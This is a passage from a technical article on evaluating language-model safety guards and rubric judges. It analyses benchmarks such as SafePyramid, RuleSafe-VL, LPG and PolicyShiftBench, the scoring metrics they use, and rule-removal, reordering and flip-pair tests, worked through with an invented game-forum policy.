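For case i, let Gᵢ be the set of rules that the chatbot broke according to the labels, and Pᵢ the set the model listed. FPᵢ is the number of rules the model wrongly listed, and FNᵢ is the number it missed. Exact match requires both to be zero. Zhang and colleagues also use two less strict measures.

The rule matching rate (RMR) allows some errors, depending on a threshold τ:

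mᵢ(τ) = 1 if max(FPᵢ, FNᵢ) ≤ ⌊(1 − τ)|Gᵢ|⌋, and 0 otherwise

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and |Gᵢ| is the number of violated rules. RMR is the average of mᵢ(τ) over all cases and over the thresholds 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. At τ = 1.0, mᵢ(τ) allows no errors, so it is the same as exact match.

The rule disagreement rate (RDR) adds up the errors over all cases and divides them by the number of rules that appear in either list:

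RDR = Σ(FPᵢ + FNᵢ) / Σ|Pᵢ ∪ Gᵢ|

Suppose the chatbot broke six rules, and the model lists five of them and nothing else. Then FP = 0 and FN = 1. The four thresholds allow 1, 1, 0 and 0 errors, so the case passes two of them and contributes 0.5 to RMR. It contributes 0 to exact match, and its disagreement is 1/6, or about 17%.

In a real case with six violations, GPT-5.5 missed one rule and added a wrong one. RMR again gives 0.5, because the formula uses only the larger of the two counts, but disagreement rises to 2/7, or about 29%. RMR also effectively counts exact match twice when fewer than ten rules are violated, because a threshold of 0.9 then allows no errors.

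### Results for general models and guards

The table gives exact match for seven of the twelve models that had to list violations of the full policy.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.8% | 30.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 30.2% | 13.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
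| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

Zhang and colleagues call GPT-5.5 the best model because it has the highest average RMR (54.2%, against 52.9% for Claude Opus 4.7), but the two are practically tied on exact match. These scores exclude refusals, which are also failures for a working guard, and GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of the cases, more than any other model.

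A good score on separate rules is a poor predictor of scores at the other levels. Grok 4.3 beats Gemini 3.5 Flash by more than 11 points at level 0 but gets barely a quarter of Gemini's score at level 2. The two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI built specifically to apply written policies, do tolerably at level 0 but almost never get a whole case right at higher levels.

Exact match is a harsh measure. At τ = 0.8, a typical case can have one missed rule and one wrongly added rule and still pass, and GPT-5.5 passes 84.8%, 74.6% and 44.5% of cases at the three levels. So most of its exact-match failures at the first two levels are near misses. If a guard only has to flag a conversation for human review, missing one violation out of six may not matter. It matters more if the guard sends users notices that cite particular rules, or if some rules carry heavier penalties.

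### How much of the drop comes from having more rules

A longer policy gives a model more chances to make a mistake, even if no single rule is harder. Suppose a model decides each rule correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent. For a policy with K rules, exact match is then pᴷ, so p can be estimated as the K-th root of the exact match score. For GPT-5.5, this gives:

| | Rules (K) | Exact match | Estimated accuracy per rule | Exact match if accuracy had stayed at 96.2% |
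|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 16.1 | 54.0% | 96.2% | 54% |
| Level 1 | 28.7 | 35.3% | 96.4% | 33% |
| Level 2 | 33.0 | 12.9% | 94.0% | 28% |

On this estimate, the drop from level 0 to level 1 may come mostly from having more rules. The extra rules alone would have left GPT-5.5 at about 28% on level 2, so the drop to that level must also have another cause.

Zhang and colleagues do not report these figures. The estimate treats all rules as equally hard and all errors as independent, and it uses the average policy length for every case.

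RDR gives a second estimate that doesn't assume errors are independent. At level 0, an RDR of 10.3% and an average of 5.5 violated rules imply about 0.57 errors per case if all the errors are misses, or 0.63 if all are wrong additions. Dividing by 16.1 rules, we estimate that GPT-5.5 decides 96.1% to 96.5% of rules correctly. The same calculation gives 96.0% to 96.6% at level 1 and 90.8% to 93.7% at level 2. The ranges for levels 0 and 1 match the earlier estimates, but the range for level 2 is lower than its earlier estimate, which suggests that errors at that level are concentrated in some cases and absent from others.

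Conditional rules are a bigger problem for the estimate. They never belong on the list of violations, so they may be easy to get right. If they are excluded from the calculation, level 1 has about 22 rules to decide, and GPT-5.5's accuracy per rule falls slightly, to 95.3%. By that count, the extra rules explain a little over half of the first drop.

The explanation also doesn't fit every model. If gpt-oss-safeguard-120b had kept its level 0 accuracy per rule, it would have scored about 18% at level 1, but it scored 2.0%. Accuracy per rule is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that never listed a violation would decide 66% of the rules correctly at level 0 and 79% at level 2.

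### Asking about one rule at a time

Zhang and colleagues also tested some models by asking about each rule separately and combining the answers. Exact match changed as follows:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
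| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The guard gains a great deal at level 1 and beats GPT-5.5's score on the whole policy. GPT-5.5 gains 16 points at level 1 and none at level 2, and it loses 6 points at level 0, which Zhang and colleagues don't explain.

The level 1 result complicates the estimate above. GPT-5.5 still had the same number of rules to decide, yet it did slightly better than at level 0, so having more rules is not enough to cause a drop. But the researchers also changed a second thing by giving the model the relevant parts of the policy already organised. The model no longer had to work out which exceptions and conditions affected the rule in question, which may have been the hard part.

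An operator could do the same. Someone has to record once, for each rule, which other rules modify it, and software can then assemble a short prompt for each question. The drawback is that a policy with 29 rules needs up to 29 questions per conversation. The method also won't make a weak guard accurate. DynaGuard, which was tested only this way because it gives a single pass-or-fail verdict, scored 6.5% at level 0 and practically zero on the other levels.

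### Reasoning effort and agent harnesses

The main results come from models at their highest reasoning effort. Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-5.5 at low and very high effort. RMR hardly differed at level 0, but very high effort raised it by 5.5 points at level 1 and 14.5 points at level 2. An operator who tested low effort only on simple rules could easily conclude that effort makes no difference.

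The researchers also tried agent harnesses, programs that let a model work in several steps and check intermediate results. They used a subset of 300 cases per level. With the harness Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7's exact match rose from 33.3% to 41.1% at level 1, but only from 19.4% to 20.4% at level 2. Its disagreement rate at level 2 fell much more, from 36.2% to 25.8%, so it made fewer mistakes without getting many more cases entirely right. These results are comparable only with others from the same subset, because the model's exact match at level 2 without a harness was 13.7% on the full set, compared with 19.4% on the subset.

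### The mistakes GPT-5.5 makes

At level 0, nearly all errors concern decisive rules, and in 54% of the sampled GPT-5.5 errors, the model had matched keywords without checking what the rule covered. One rule forbade the chatbot to suggest that an AI could qualify as a co-author because of how much text it wrote. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged a reply saying that some might argue for giving credit, but that most guidelines rule out AI co-authors. It made a similar mistake with a distractor that forbade "exact" deletion deadlines, when the chatbot had only suggested deleting data "after the event, perhaps".

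At level 1, exception rules become the main source of errors for most models. GPT-5.5's most common mistake with them, at 43% of the sampled errors, was applying an exception whose conditions weren't met. But Zhang and colleagues' example, from level 2, is debatable. An exception applied if the user's inquiry was "exclusively" about balancing religious freedom against child welfare. One message was about exactly that, while others asked for practical criteria. GPT-5.5 applied the exception to that one message, but according to the labels, it should have considered the whole conversation. The rule doesn't specify whether to judge a single message or the whole conversation, and checking whether people agreed on the answer might have exposed the problem.

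GPT-5.5 often lists a conditional rule as a violation in its own right at level 2, where the error rate is 26% per case, up from 2% at level 1. This is the same kind of mistake as saying a forum post broke rule 3, which is only a definition. The model may have detected that the chatbot failed to meet a requirement, then reported the failure under the wrong rule number.

This could explain much of the second drop, though probably not all of it. If those cases contained no other errors, fixing them would raise exact match at level 2 to about 39%. But in the published example, GPT-5.5 also missed two violations and wrongly added another rule. An operator can remove this particular error without changing the model by marking which rules are conditional and having software delete them from the model's list.

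### What the levels and labels leave uncertain

Level 2 policies differ from level 1 policies in several ways besides the invented framework, although Zhang and colleagues attribute the confusion about conditional rules to the framework on the grounds that everything else stayed the same. Level 2 policies are longer, contain more conditional rules and come from a different model. In the smart-home example, the rules are also in a different order. At level 1, the exceptions and conditions follow the basic rules in blocks, while at level 2 all four kinds of rule are mixed together.

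The rules also differ. The level 2 checklist required each rule to keep the exact logical meaning of its ordinary counterpart, but also required the rules to have different triggers and logic from those at earlier levels. A policy probably can't meet both requirements, and the smart-home policy at level 2 is clearly a new set of rules. So the fall from 35.3% to 12.9% doesn't measure how much harder a rule becomes for a model just because its terms are unfamiliar.

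There is no human baseline either, so nobody knows how many of these cases a trained moderator would get entirely right. Label errors would lower everyone's score, and they compound as a model's errors do. If 99% of the labels were correct and the mistakes were independent, a perfect model would match about 85% of cases at level 0 and 72% at level 2.

The level 2 labels seem the least reliable. When GPT-5.5 judged one rule at a time, it did a similar job to the models that voted on the labels, one of which was its predecessor, GPT-5.4. Yet it reproduced the full set of labels in only 12.1% of cases. Perhaps the quiz, the checklist and the majority vote made the voters much more accurate than GPT-5.5 alone. The experts' agreement on the samples supports that, but "over 90%" still allows many errors in a list of 33 rules. There is little sign that models did better on policies written by their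 own family. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the level 2 policies, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than a point above Gemini 3.5 Flash on them.

### Where the chain of decisions breaks

A wrong list of violations doesn't show which step went wrong. In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the steps separately, using 2,166 image-text pairs. They split public policies from platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 basic rules and recorded 92 relations between them, such as one rule overriding another. They then gave ten models four tasks. Except in the last row, the scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer.

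| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Identify which basic rules a case satisfies | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Identify how the rules relate to each other | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Say whether there is enough information to decide | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Decide once the missing context is supplied | 67.1 | 91.5 |
| Percentage of cases decided correctly in every context | 35.4 | 84.2 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that identifying relations between rules is the main bottleneck. They are right about small models and specialised guards. LLaVAGuard-7B, a safety model, had the highest score for recognising prohibited content, 83.7, but scored only 4.7 on relations. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model of the same size, scored 25.6 on relations. Training a model to spot harm evidently doesn't teach it how rules modify one another.

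The conclusion is less convincing for the best models because they trail the experts by a similar amount, 22 to 24 points, on each of the four tasks. The largest gap is in the last row, where a post's audience or purpose can change the correct decision. Even the best model got every version right for only about a third of the cases.

Supplying the missing step doesn't reliably help. When the researchers gave models the basic rules and their relations, and asked them whether they had enough information to decide, the largest gain was 5.5 points, and GPT-5.4's score fell by 3.8. Guided reasoning helped even less. Organising the policy helped a great deal at level 1 of SafePyramid, but there the models had to decide whether the chatbot broke a rule, while here they had to recognise that they couldn't decide yet.

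Each task is also a separate test in which models don't build on their earlier answers, so the scores don't show how an error at one step affects the next. The human figures are averages for two experts on a subset of the cases.

### Many constraints at once

Writing tasks test how errors accumulate more cleanly, because a program can check the results. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on writing short texts that met between 1 and 12 constraints, such as having exactly three paragraphs or avoiding a certain letter. With eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time on average, but met all eight only 5.7% of the time.

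Vasileva found only weak correlations between failures on different constraints and concludes that they are nearly independent, but predictions that assume independence are not quite right. If failures were independent, a 41% success rate on each constraint would give complete success less than 0.1% of the time. Averaging strong and weak models together explains part of the difference between the predicted and observed rates, but the difference also appears for GPT-5.5 alone. With six constraints, it met each one 85.8% of the time, which would imply complete success in 40% of the texts, but it met all six in at least half. Multiplying success rates is therefore too pessimistic here, because small correlations add up. The estimate for SafePyramid has the same weakness.

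GPT-5.5 also met each constraint less often as the number of constraints grew, from 98.4% with one to 80.2% with eight and 53.0% with twelve. But its estimated accuracy per rule in SafePyramid held steady from level 0 to level 1. The difference may arise because a writer has to satisfy all the constraints with the same words, so meeting one can make another harder, while a guard's decision on one rule needn't affect the next unless the policy connects them.

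Vasileva found that giving models five attempts brought only about two fifths of the improvement that independent attempts would have, because the models tended to fail again on the same texts. Running a guard several times and taking a majority vote may therefore correct fewer errors than one would hope. Vasileva also found that Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when its output limit was raised from 4,096 tokens to 16,384, so a low score may just mean that the model ran out of space.

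The scope of constraints matters as well as their number. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, had 17 models write documents in which each constraint applied either to one section or to the whole text. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 when constraints applied to single sections and 0.71 when they applied to the whole document, even though the whole-document tasks had far fewer constraints. Among tasks with ten constraints or fewer, all but one of the models compared still did significantly worse on the whole-document tasks. Constraints elsewhere in a document had little effect on the strongest models' scores for a given section, but GPT-5 nano's score for the section fell by about 5.5% with each step up in the density of those other constraints.

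The model that does the checking has a related problem. Goldstein and colleagues compared a judge model's decisions with human labels for 305 pairs of constraints and responses. Given the full request and the full document, the judge accepted 292 pairs, while people accepted 227. Its macro-F1 rose from 0.54 to 0.73 when it saw only the passage that the constraint applied to and a correspondingly short request. The equivalent for a guard would be to show it only the relevant turns of a conversation. That is easy when a rule concerns a single message, but risky when an exception depends on something the user said much earlier.

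### Scoring the forum's guard

For the game forum, the operator needs posts that cover each way the rules can combine. They should include live coaching about practice and league matches, each with and without the tag. Some posts should name a ranked player without giving advice, both during a match and after it. Two moderators should independently list the rules each post breaks. The share of posts on which their lists match exactly gives the human comparison that SafePyramid lacks.

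The operator should then record exact match and, for each rule, how often the guard missed it and how often the guard cited it wrongly. A total score of 85% could come from scattered mistakes or from the guard ignoring the tag every time.

A guard is more likely to get every rule right on a post when the policy is short. Posts on the forum can break only two rules, so a guard that decides each one correctly 96% of the time would get about 92% of posts entirely right if its errors were independent. If the forum added 20 more rules and the guard's accuracy on each rule stayed the same, the share of posts it got entirely right would fall to about 41%.

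## Check that the verdict depends on the written rule

A guard can score high without using the policy if its learned defaults happen to agree with the rules. Many of the Bluesky labels that Majumdar and colleagues used can't rule this out.

An operator can check whether the verdict depends on the written rule by changing the policy and keeping the post the same. A removal test deletes only the violated rule, and the verdict should change. A reordering test shuffles the rules, and the verdict should stay the same. A flip pair puts the same post under two policies that require opposite verdicts, and the guard should get both right.

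### Running the tests on the forum's policy

Take post C, "Varga is playing on the east server right now." It breaks rule 1 because rule 3 counts naming a ranked player in mid-match as live coaching. A removal test has three steps:

1. Run the guard with the full policy and keep the posts that it correctly flags.
2. For each post, delete only the rule that makes it a violation, which for post C is rule 3.
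3. Run the guard again and count how many of these posts it now allows.

Nothing left in the policy forbids post C, so the guard should allow it. As a control, the operator should also test the guard with only rule 2 deleted. That rule has no bearing on a league match, so the guard should still flag the post. Without this control, a guard that becomes more lenient when the policy gets shorter would seem to pass.

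The forum's rules refer to each other by number, so the operator has to update the references or give the rules names when reordering them. It also helps to run the guard twice on the original order, because some guards give different answers to identical input, and only the variation beyond that comes from the order.

In a flip pair, two clear policies require opposite labels for the same content, so a model can only get both right by following the policy (*CoPE*, 2025). The policies can differ by a single number. In *Jev-Guard* (2026), a guard was given a policy that allowed data to be kept for up to 90 days, and it called a request to keep some data for 90 days compliant. It gave the same answer after the researchers changed the limit to 30 days.

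Platforms also create flip pairs whenever they revise a policy. The test set in *Case as Judge* includes 10,000 posts whose correct labels changed after a revision. They make up only a fifth of the set, so a guard that ignored the revision could still get 80% of the labels right. An operator should therefore score the affected posts separately.

One test alone is not enough. A guard that ignored the policy completely would get a perfect score on the reordering test. So would a guard that allowed every post, and that guard would also get a perfect score on the removal test if the operator skipped step 1.

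### What happened when researchers removed the violated rule

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, removed the whole policy when testing Qwen3-4B, a small general model, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They did the same with DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained on thousands of custom policies (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025, *DynaGuard*). Without the policy, the models labeled almost everything safe and their F1 scores fell below 6%, so they did respond to having a policy.

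Removing only the violated rules had less effect. The verdict changed to safe in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, 82% for the same model with reasoning, and 36% for DynaGuard-8B. Li and colleagues conclude that DynaGuard's specialised training weakened its ability to reason about policies.

These percentages depend on which cases the researchers counted. They describe them only as the "unsafe subset", which leaves open whether a model had to flag a case before the removal. If it didn't, a model that called everything safe would score 100%, and Qwen3-4B isn't far from being such a model. We can estimate how many violations each model caught from the number of test cases N, the accuracy A and the F1 score:

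violations caught = N(1 − A) × F1 / (2(1 − F1))

Li and colleagues' F1 scores for the full policy match their results on a modified version of DynaBench, Hoover and colleagues' test set of 543 cases. On that version, Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 63.05% and an F1 of 26.88%, so it caught about 37 violations. A smaller DynaGuard model caught about 125, so there were at least that many. Qwen3-4B therefore called at least 70% of the violations safe even with the full policy. If the flip rate included those cases, it should be above 70%, but it was 64%. Li and colleagues probably counted only cases that the model had flagged before the rule was removed, which is the right method.

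However, this also means that the three percentages cover very different numbers of cases:

| Model | Violations caught (estimate) | Turned safe after removal | Caught, then correctly cleared (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37 | 64% | 24 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 117 | 82% | 96 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 100 | 36% | 36 |

The estimates assume that the removal test used the same cases as the accuracy scores. If so, DynaGuard-8B got both verdicts right more often than Qwen3-4B did without reasoning, simply because it caught more violations. The claim that training weakened its abilities also lacks the right comparison, since Hoover and colleagues built DynaGuard-8B from Qwen3-8B, which is larger than Qwen3-4B.

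Even so, 36% is a poor result, because DynaGuard-8B still called the content unsafe about two thirds of the time after the rule against it was removed. A few of those verdicts may have been reasonable, since the policies average 13.8 rules and another rule could cover the same content. An operator can exclude such cases by having a person check that the shortened policy allows the content.

### What happened when they changed the order

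For the reordering test, Li and colleagues used 2,000 cases from another dataset, GuardSet-X, and compared the original rule order with rearranged orders.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, rearranged | Cases with a consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
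| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard-8B lost 7.4 points, the largest fall, while GuardReasoner-3B, a guard trained to reason before it answers, gained 6.4. Accuracy alone can hide the problem. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B's verdict depended on the order in about 11% of cases, but its accuracy hardly moved because new errors replaced old ones.

The large standard deviations of the consistency scores, between 31 and 48 points, add no information to the averages, though Li and colleagues also cite them as a sign that verdicts flip arbitrarily. If each case counts as either consistent or inconsistent, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the average. For Qwen3-4B, p = 0.796 gives 0.403, which is the reported figure.

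### Training against these failures

Li and colleagues then trained their own guard, Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG). Each training example came with a freshly drawn and shuffled list of rules, so the model couldn't rely on a rule's position. The model had to give the number of any violated rule. It reasoned in internal states instead of written text, which made it faster.

LPG scored 96.9% on GuardSet-X, against 81.7% for DynaGuard-8B, but LPG had been trained on other examples from GuardSet-X. On the modified DynaBench, which contained shuffled policies and policies without the violated rule, the two were nearly tied, at 72.2% and 71.8%.

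*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) later applied these tests to LPG itself. Its verdicts were 92.5% consistent under reordering, so the shuffling seems to have worked. But when the researchers deleted the violated rule in 182 cases that LPG had flagged, it changed its verdict to safe in only 44.5% of them. When they instead replaced the rule with one that permitted the same thing, it did so in just 7.1%.

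Surprisingly, explicit permission had less effect than having no rule. LPG may partly match the topic of a rule to the topic of the content, and give too little weight to whether the rule forbids or allows it. If so, a forum that wants to lift a ban should delete the old rule rather than add a sentence allowing the behaviour, because that sentence might cause LPG to keep flagging it.

### A pair score for the forum

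Suppose the forum is considering a second version of its policy, in which rule 3 says the opposite: "Naming a ranked player while that player's match is in progress does not count as live coaching if the post gives no advice." The operator picks ten posts and runs the guard on each of them under both versions. Four of the posts name a ranked player during a league match without giving advice, so the original policy forbids them and the new one allows them. The results are invented:

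| Post | Correct: original / new | Guard: original / new | Both right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Varga is playing on the east server right now." | Flag / allow | Allow / allow | No |
| "Good luck to Okafor, whose semi-final has just started!" | Flag / allow | Allow / allow | No |
| "Moreau is an embarrassment tonight." | Flag / allow | Flag / flag | No |
| "Lindqvist is two rounds down." | Flag / allow | Flag / allow | Yes |
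| Six posts with the same correct verdict under both versions | – | All 12 verdicts correct | – |

The guard got 5 of the 8 verdicts right on the first four posts and all 12 on the others, so its accuracy was 17/20, or 85%. If the operator had tested only one version, the guard would have scored 80% on the original or 90% on the new one. These scores look respectable, but the pair score, the share of flip pairs with both verdicts right, was 1/4, or 25%. On three of the four posts that depend on rule 3, the guard gave the same verdict under both versions of the rule. It allowed two friendly posts and flagged an insult, consistent with its learned defaults.

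The six unaffected posts account for most of the difference. They are still useful controls, because a guard that changed its verdict on every post would do well on the flip pairs but badly on these.

The guard's accuracy on the flip pairs limits its pair score. If it gets a fraction *a* of those verdicts right, its pair score must lie between 2*a* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and *a*. Here *a* is 62.5%, so with four pairs the pair score can only be 25% or 50%. The guard scored 25% because it never got both sides of a pair wrong. A guard that always ignores the change gets exactly one side of every pair right, so its accuracy is 50% and its pair score is zero. Tossing a coin for each verdict would give an average pair score of 25%.

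### PolicyShiftBench

In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built PolicyShiftBench, a large test of this kind for guards that check images. It has 2,000 cases but only 265 images, because each image appears under 7.55 policies on average. All but three of the images are acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others.

For example, a clear photo of someone's face is allowed under a privacy policy for social media, but not under one for street maps, which forbids identifiable faces. Each prompt contains seven policies, one for each area of risk, such as privacy, violence or nudity. The guard must block the image if it breaks any of them.

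To produce the labels, Song and colleagues had three models record simple facts about each image, such as whether it shows a face or a licence plate, and took the majority answer. A program then applied each policy to those facts. This separates disagreements about what an image shows from disagreements about what the policy says. Human reviewers judged 95% of the sampled labels reasonable.

The pair score works as it does for the forum, except that an image may have several flip pairs. If two policies forbid an image and one allows it, there are two pairs, and a guard that gets only one of them right scores 1/2 for that image. Song and colleagues calculate this score for each image and area of risk, then average the results.

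| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1 | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B (specialised guard) | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 (specialised guard) | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| People | 89.0 | 90.1 | not reported |

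The two specialised guards do far worse than a coin toss on pairs, which is only possible if a guard gives nearly the same verdict on an image under every policy. Song and colleagues describe GuardReasoner-VL-3B's F1 as reasonable, but that is generous. Half of the cases are violations, so a guard that blocked every image would have an F1 of 66.7.

The best general models get about half of the pairs right. People would get about 79% right if their errors were independent, so the gap is real, although some pairs contain a doubtful label. Reasoning helps a general model somewhat. It raised the pair score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 18.6 to 29.8.

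### The effect of training on policy shifts

Song and colleagues made PolicyShiftGuard-7B from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had a pair score of only 4.8. They trained it in two stages. In the first, it saw 3,000 examples in which the order and numbering of the policies varied. In the second, it saw 1,908 pairs in which one policy blocked an image and another allowed it. For each pair, the training added a penalty:

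penalty = max(0, m − [s(block | strict policy) − s(block | lenient policy)])

Here, s is the model's score for blocking the image. The penalty is zero only when s is higher under the strict policy by at least a margin m. A model that gives the image the same score under both policies is always penalized.

| Pair score | Policies used in stage one | New policies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage one | 83.1 | 57.5 | 70.3 |
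| After stage two | 73.8 | 70.4 | 72.1 |

Most of the improvement came from the first stage. Training on pairs then made the model better on new policies and worse on the ones it had already practised, with little change in the average. For an operator who writes new policies, the gain probably outweighs the loss. When Song and colleagues ran the second stage with the penalty, F1 rose from 72.9 to 76.9, but without the penalty it fell to 59.2, so showing the model more examples near the boundary was evidently not enough.

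Practice with flip pairs taught PolicyShiftGuard-7B to follow many policies it hadn't seen, but not one that reversed the usual rule. That policy is for a service that verifies identities, and it blocks every image except those of identity documents and bank cards. The reversal makes it a good example of an unfamiliar rule. The model decided only 15.3% of the new privacy cases correctly, compared with 51.3% for GPT-5.4 and 92.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. The pair score probably doesn't reflect this failure, because this is the only new privacy policy and so no image can appear under two new privacy policies.

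### Why a good explanation is weak evidence

A study of reclaimed slurs gives some reason to doubt that reading a guard's explanations would work as well as running all these tests, though it would be much easier. Reclaimed slurs are ones that members of the targeted group also use among themselves to express pride or affection. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts that each contained one of three such slurs and had been annotated by at least five people from the relevant community.

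Chance and Chang asked the five systems that could explain their answers whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory, first with a basic prompt and then with one that defined both terms. They conclude that the definitions changed how the models justified their decisions more than they changed the decisions.

The explanations did change with the prompt. With the basic prompt, they tended to mention features of the post, such as emoji and hashtags. With the definitions, they used many words from the prompt, including "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride", for both derogatory and non-derogatory verdicts. "Reclamatory", a word found only in the prompt with definitions, became the most characteristic word in explanations of why one of the slurs was derogatory.

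But the decisions changed too. F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for four systems, including GPT-4o, and fell for two others. These changes are substantial, and they can't be compared with the changes in wording on a common scale. The second prompt also included an instruction to assume, as the annotators had been asked to, that the author belonged to the community. The basic prompt lacked this instruction, so the definitions may account for only part of the improvement. The models are also old, and newer ones may use definitions better.

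A model can repeat the definition in its explanation whichever verdict it gives, so the repetition can't show whether the definition affected the verdict. Repeating the definition isn't suspicious in itself, since a careful moderator might also write that a post shows no camaraderie and is therefore derogatory. Chance and Chang acknowledge that word counts cannot measure the depth of a model's reasoning.

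ShieldGemma, one of the systems, gives only a probability that a post breaks the policy, with no explanation. Chance and Chang added a sentence to its policy saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. The probability fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, partly because ShieldGemma had become more lenient overall. An operator who tested only posts that the new sentence was meant to protect would have missed the drop for derogatory uses.

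Citing the right rule is not much better evidence that the verdict depends on it. In the later tests, LPG correctly identified the violated rule by number 91–95% of the time, yet more than half of its verdicts stayed the same after the researchers deleted that rule. LPG could evidently find the rule that matched the content, but often reached the same verdict without it.

An explanation is still useful for choosing what to test. If the forum's guard flags post C and explains that the post names a ranked player in mid-match, the operator can delete rule 3 and run the guard again. If the guard still flags the post, something other than rule 3 was enough to produce the verdict.

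## Check a judge against its rubric

Deleting or reversing a rule is a good test of a guard because the correct verdict is usually clear. When a judge grades an answer or picks the better of two, though, there is often no correct grade to compare against, and a criterion such as "clear" or "helpful" leaves room for its own preferences. Its grades can look sensible even if one of the written criteria has no effect on them.

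Suppose the game forum publishes a tip of the day. Members send in drafts, and a judge grades them against an invented rubric:

1. The tip is correct for the current version of the game.
2. It is about the topic in its title.
3. It is polite.
4. It doesn't reveal the story.
5. The draft gives only one tip. A second tip makes it fail, however useful.

The fifth criterion is the unusual one, because a draft with two good tips would normally seem better than a draft with one.

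### How each format can hide a neglected criterion

If a judge gives only a single score from 1 to 5, a draft with two good tips might get a 4, and so might a slightly rude draft with one tip. You can't tell from the score whether criterion 5 affected it.

Asking for a score on each criterion as well as an overall verdict helps only if the two are connected. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four judges compare chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. They tried to predict the overall verdict o from the criterion scores f₁ to f₅:

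o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + error

Another version of the analysis included squares and products of the scores. The scores left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained, and about 90% of the variation in DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts when it did not use step-by-step reasoning. Conciseness had almost no influence on the overall verdict.

Feuer and colleagues treat the unexplained part as departure from the rubric, but their rubric also told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered in the given domain. A judge that gave correctness more weight for a maths problem than for a poem would be following that instruction, and an equation with one set of weights can't capture the difference. The instruction doesn't justify the judges' neglect of conciseness as easily.

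A pairwise choice reveals even less, because the judge only names a winner. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinical answers that won pairwise comparisons tended to score lower on safety-critical criteria than the losing answers, and were also longer.

A rubric may not determine a winner. If one draft is more polite and the other more accurate, and the rubric doesn't rank those criteria, either choice is consistent with it. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that a judge may still agree with a human evaluator, but the agreement then comes from shared taste. Its stricter rule allows a winner only if one answer is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Equal results on every criterion are a tie, and if the criteria conflict, the judge has to defer.

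A checklist with a yes or no for each criterion is the easiest format to inspect. The forum would see that a draft had passed criterion 5, unless it looked only at the total. However, *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a judge's verdict on one criterion can shift with the other criteria in the prompt, even when the answer under review stays the same. Feuer and colleagues also found that scoring criteria one at a time changed the scores considerably, but not the ranking of the chatbots. An operator should therefore test a checklist in exactly the form the judge will use.

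### The preference for longer answers

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 articles for overall quality and preferred the longer summary in about 74% of the decided pairs. The average difference was only 13 or 14 words. A rubric doesn't necessarily remove this preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a 0.59 increase in its rubric score.

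Longer answers may be better because they can cover more of what the rubric requires. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from quality with 50 pairs in which the longer answer was mostly filler and 25 in which the shorter one was a cut-down version of a complete answer. Claude slightly preferred the shorter answer to the filler and recognised the complete answer 96% of the time, so a judge does not have to favour longer answers.

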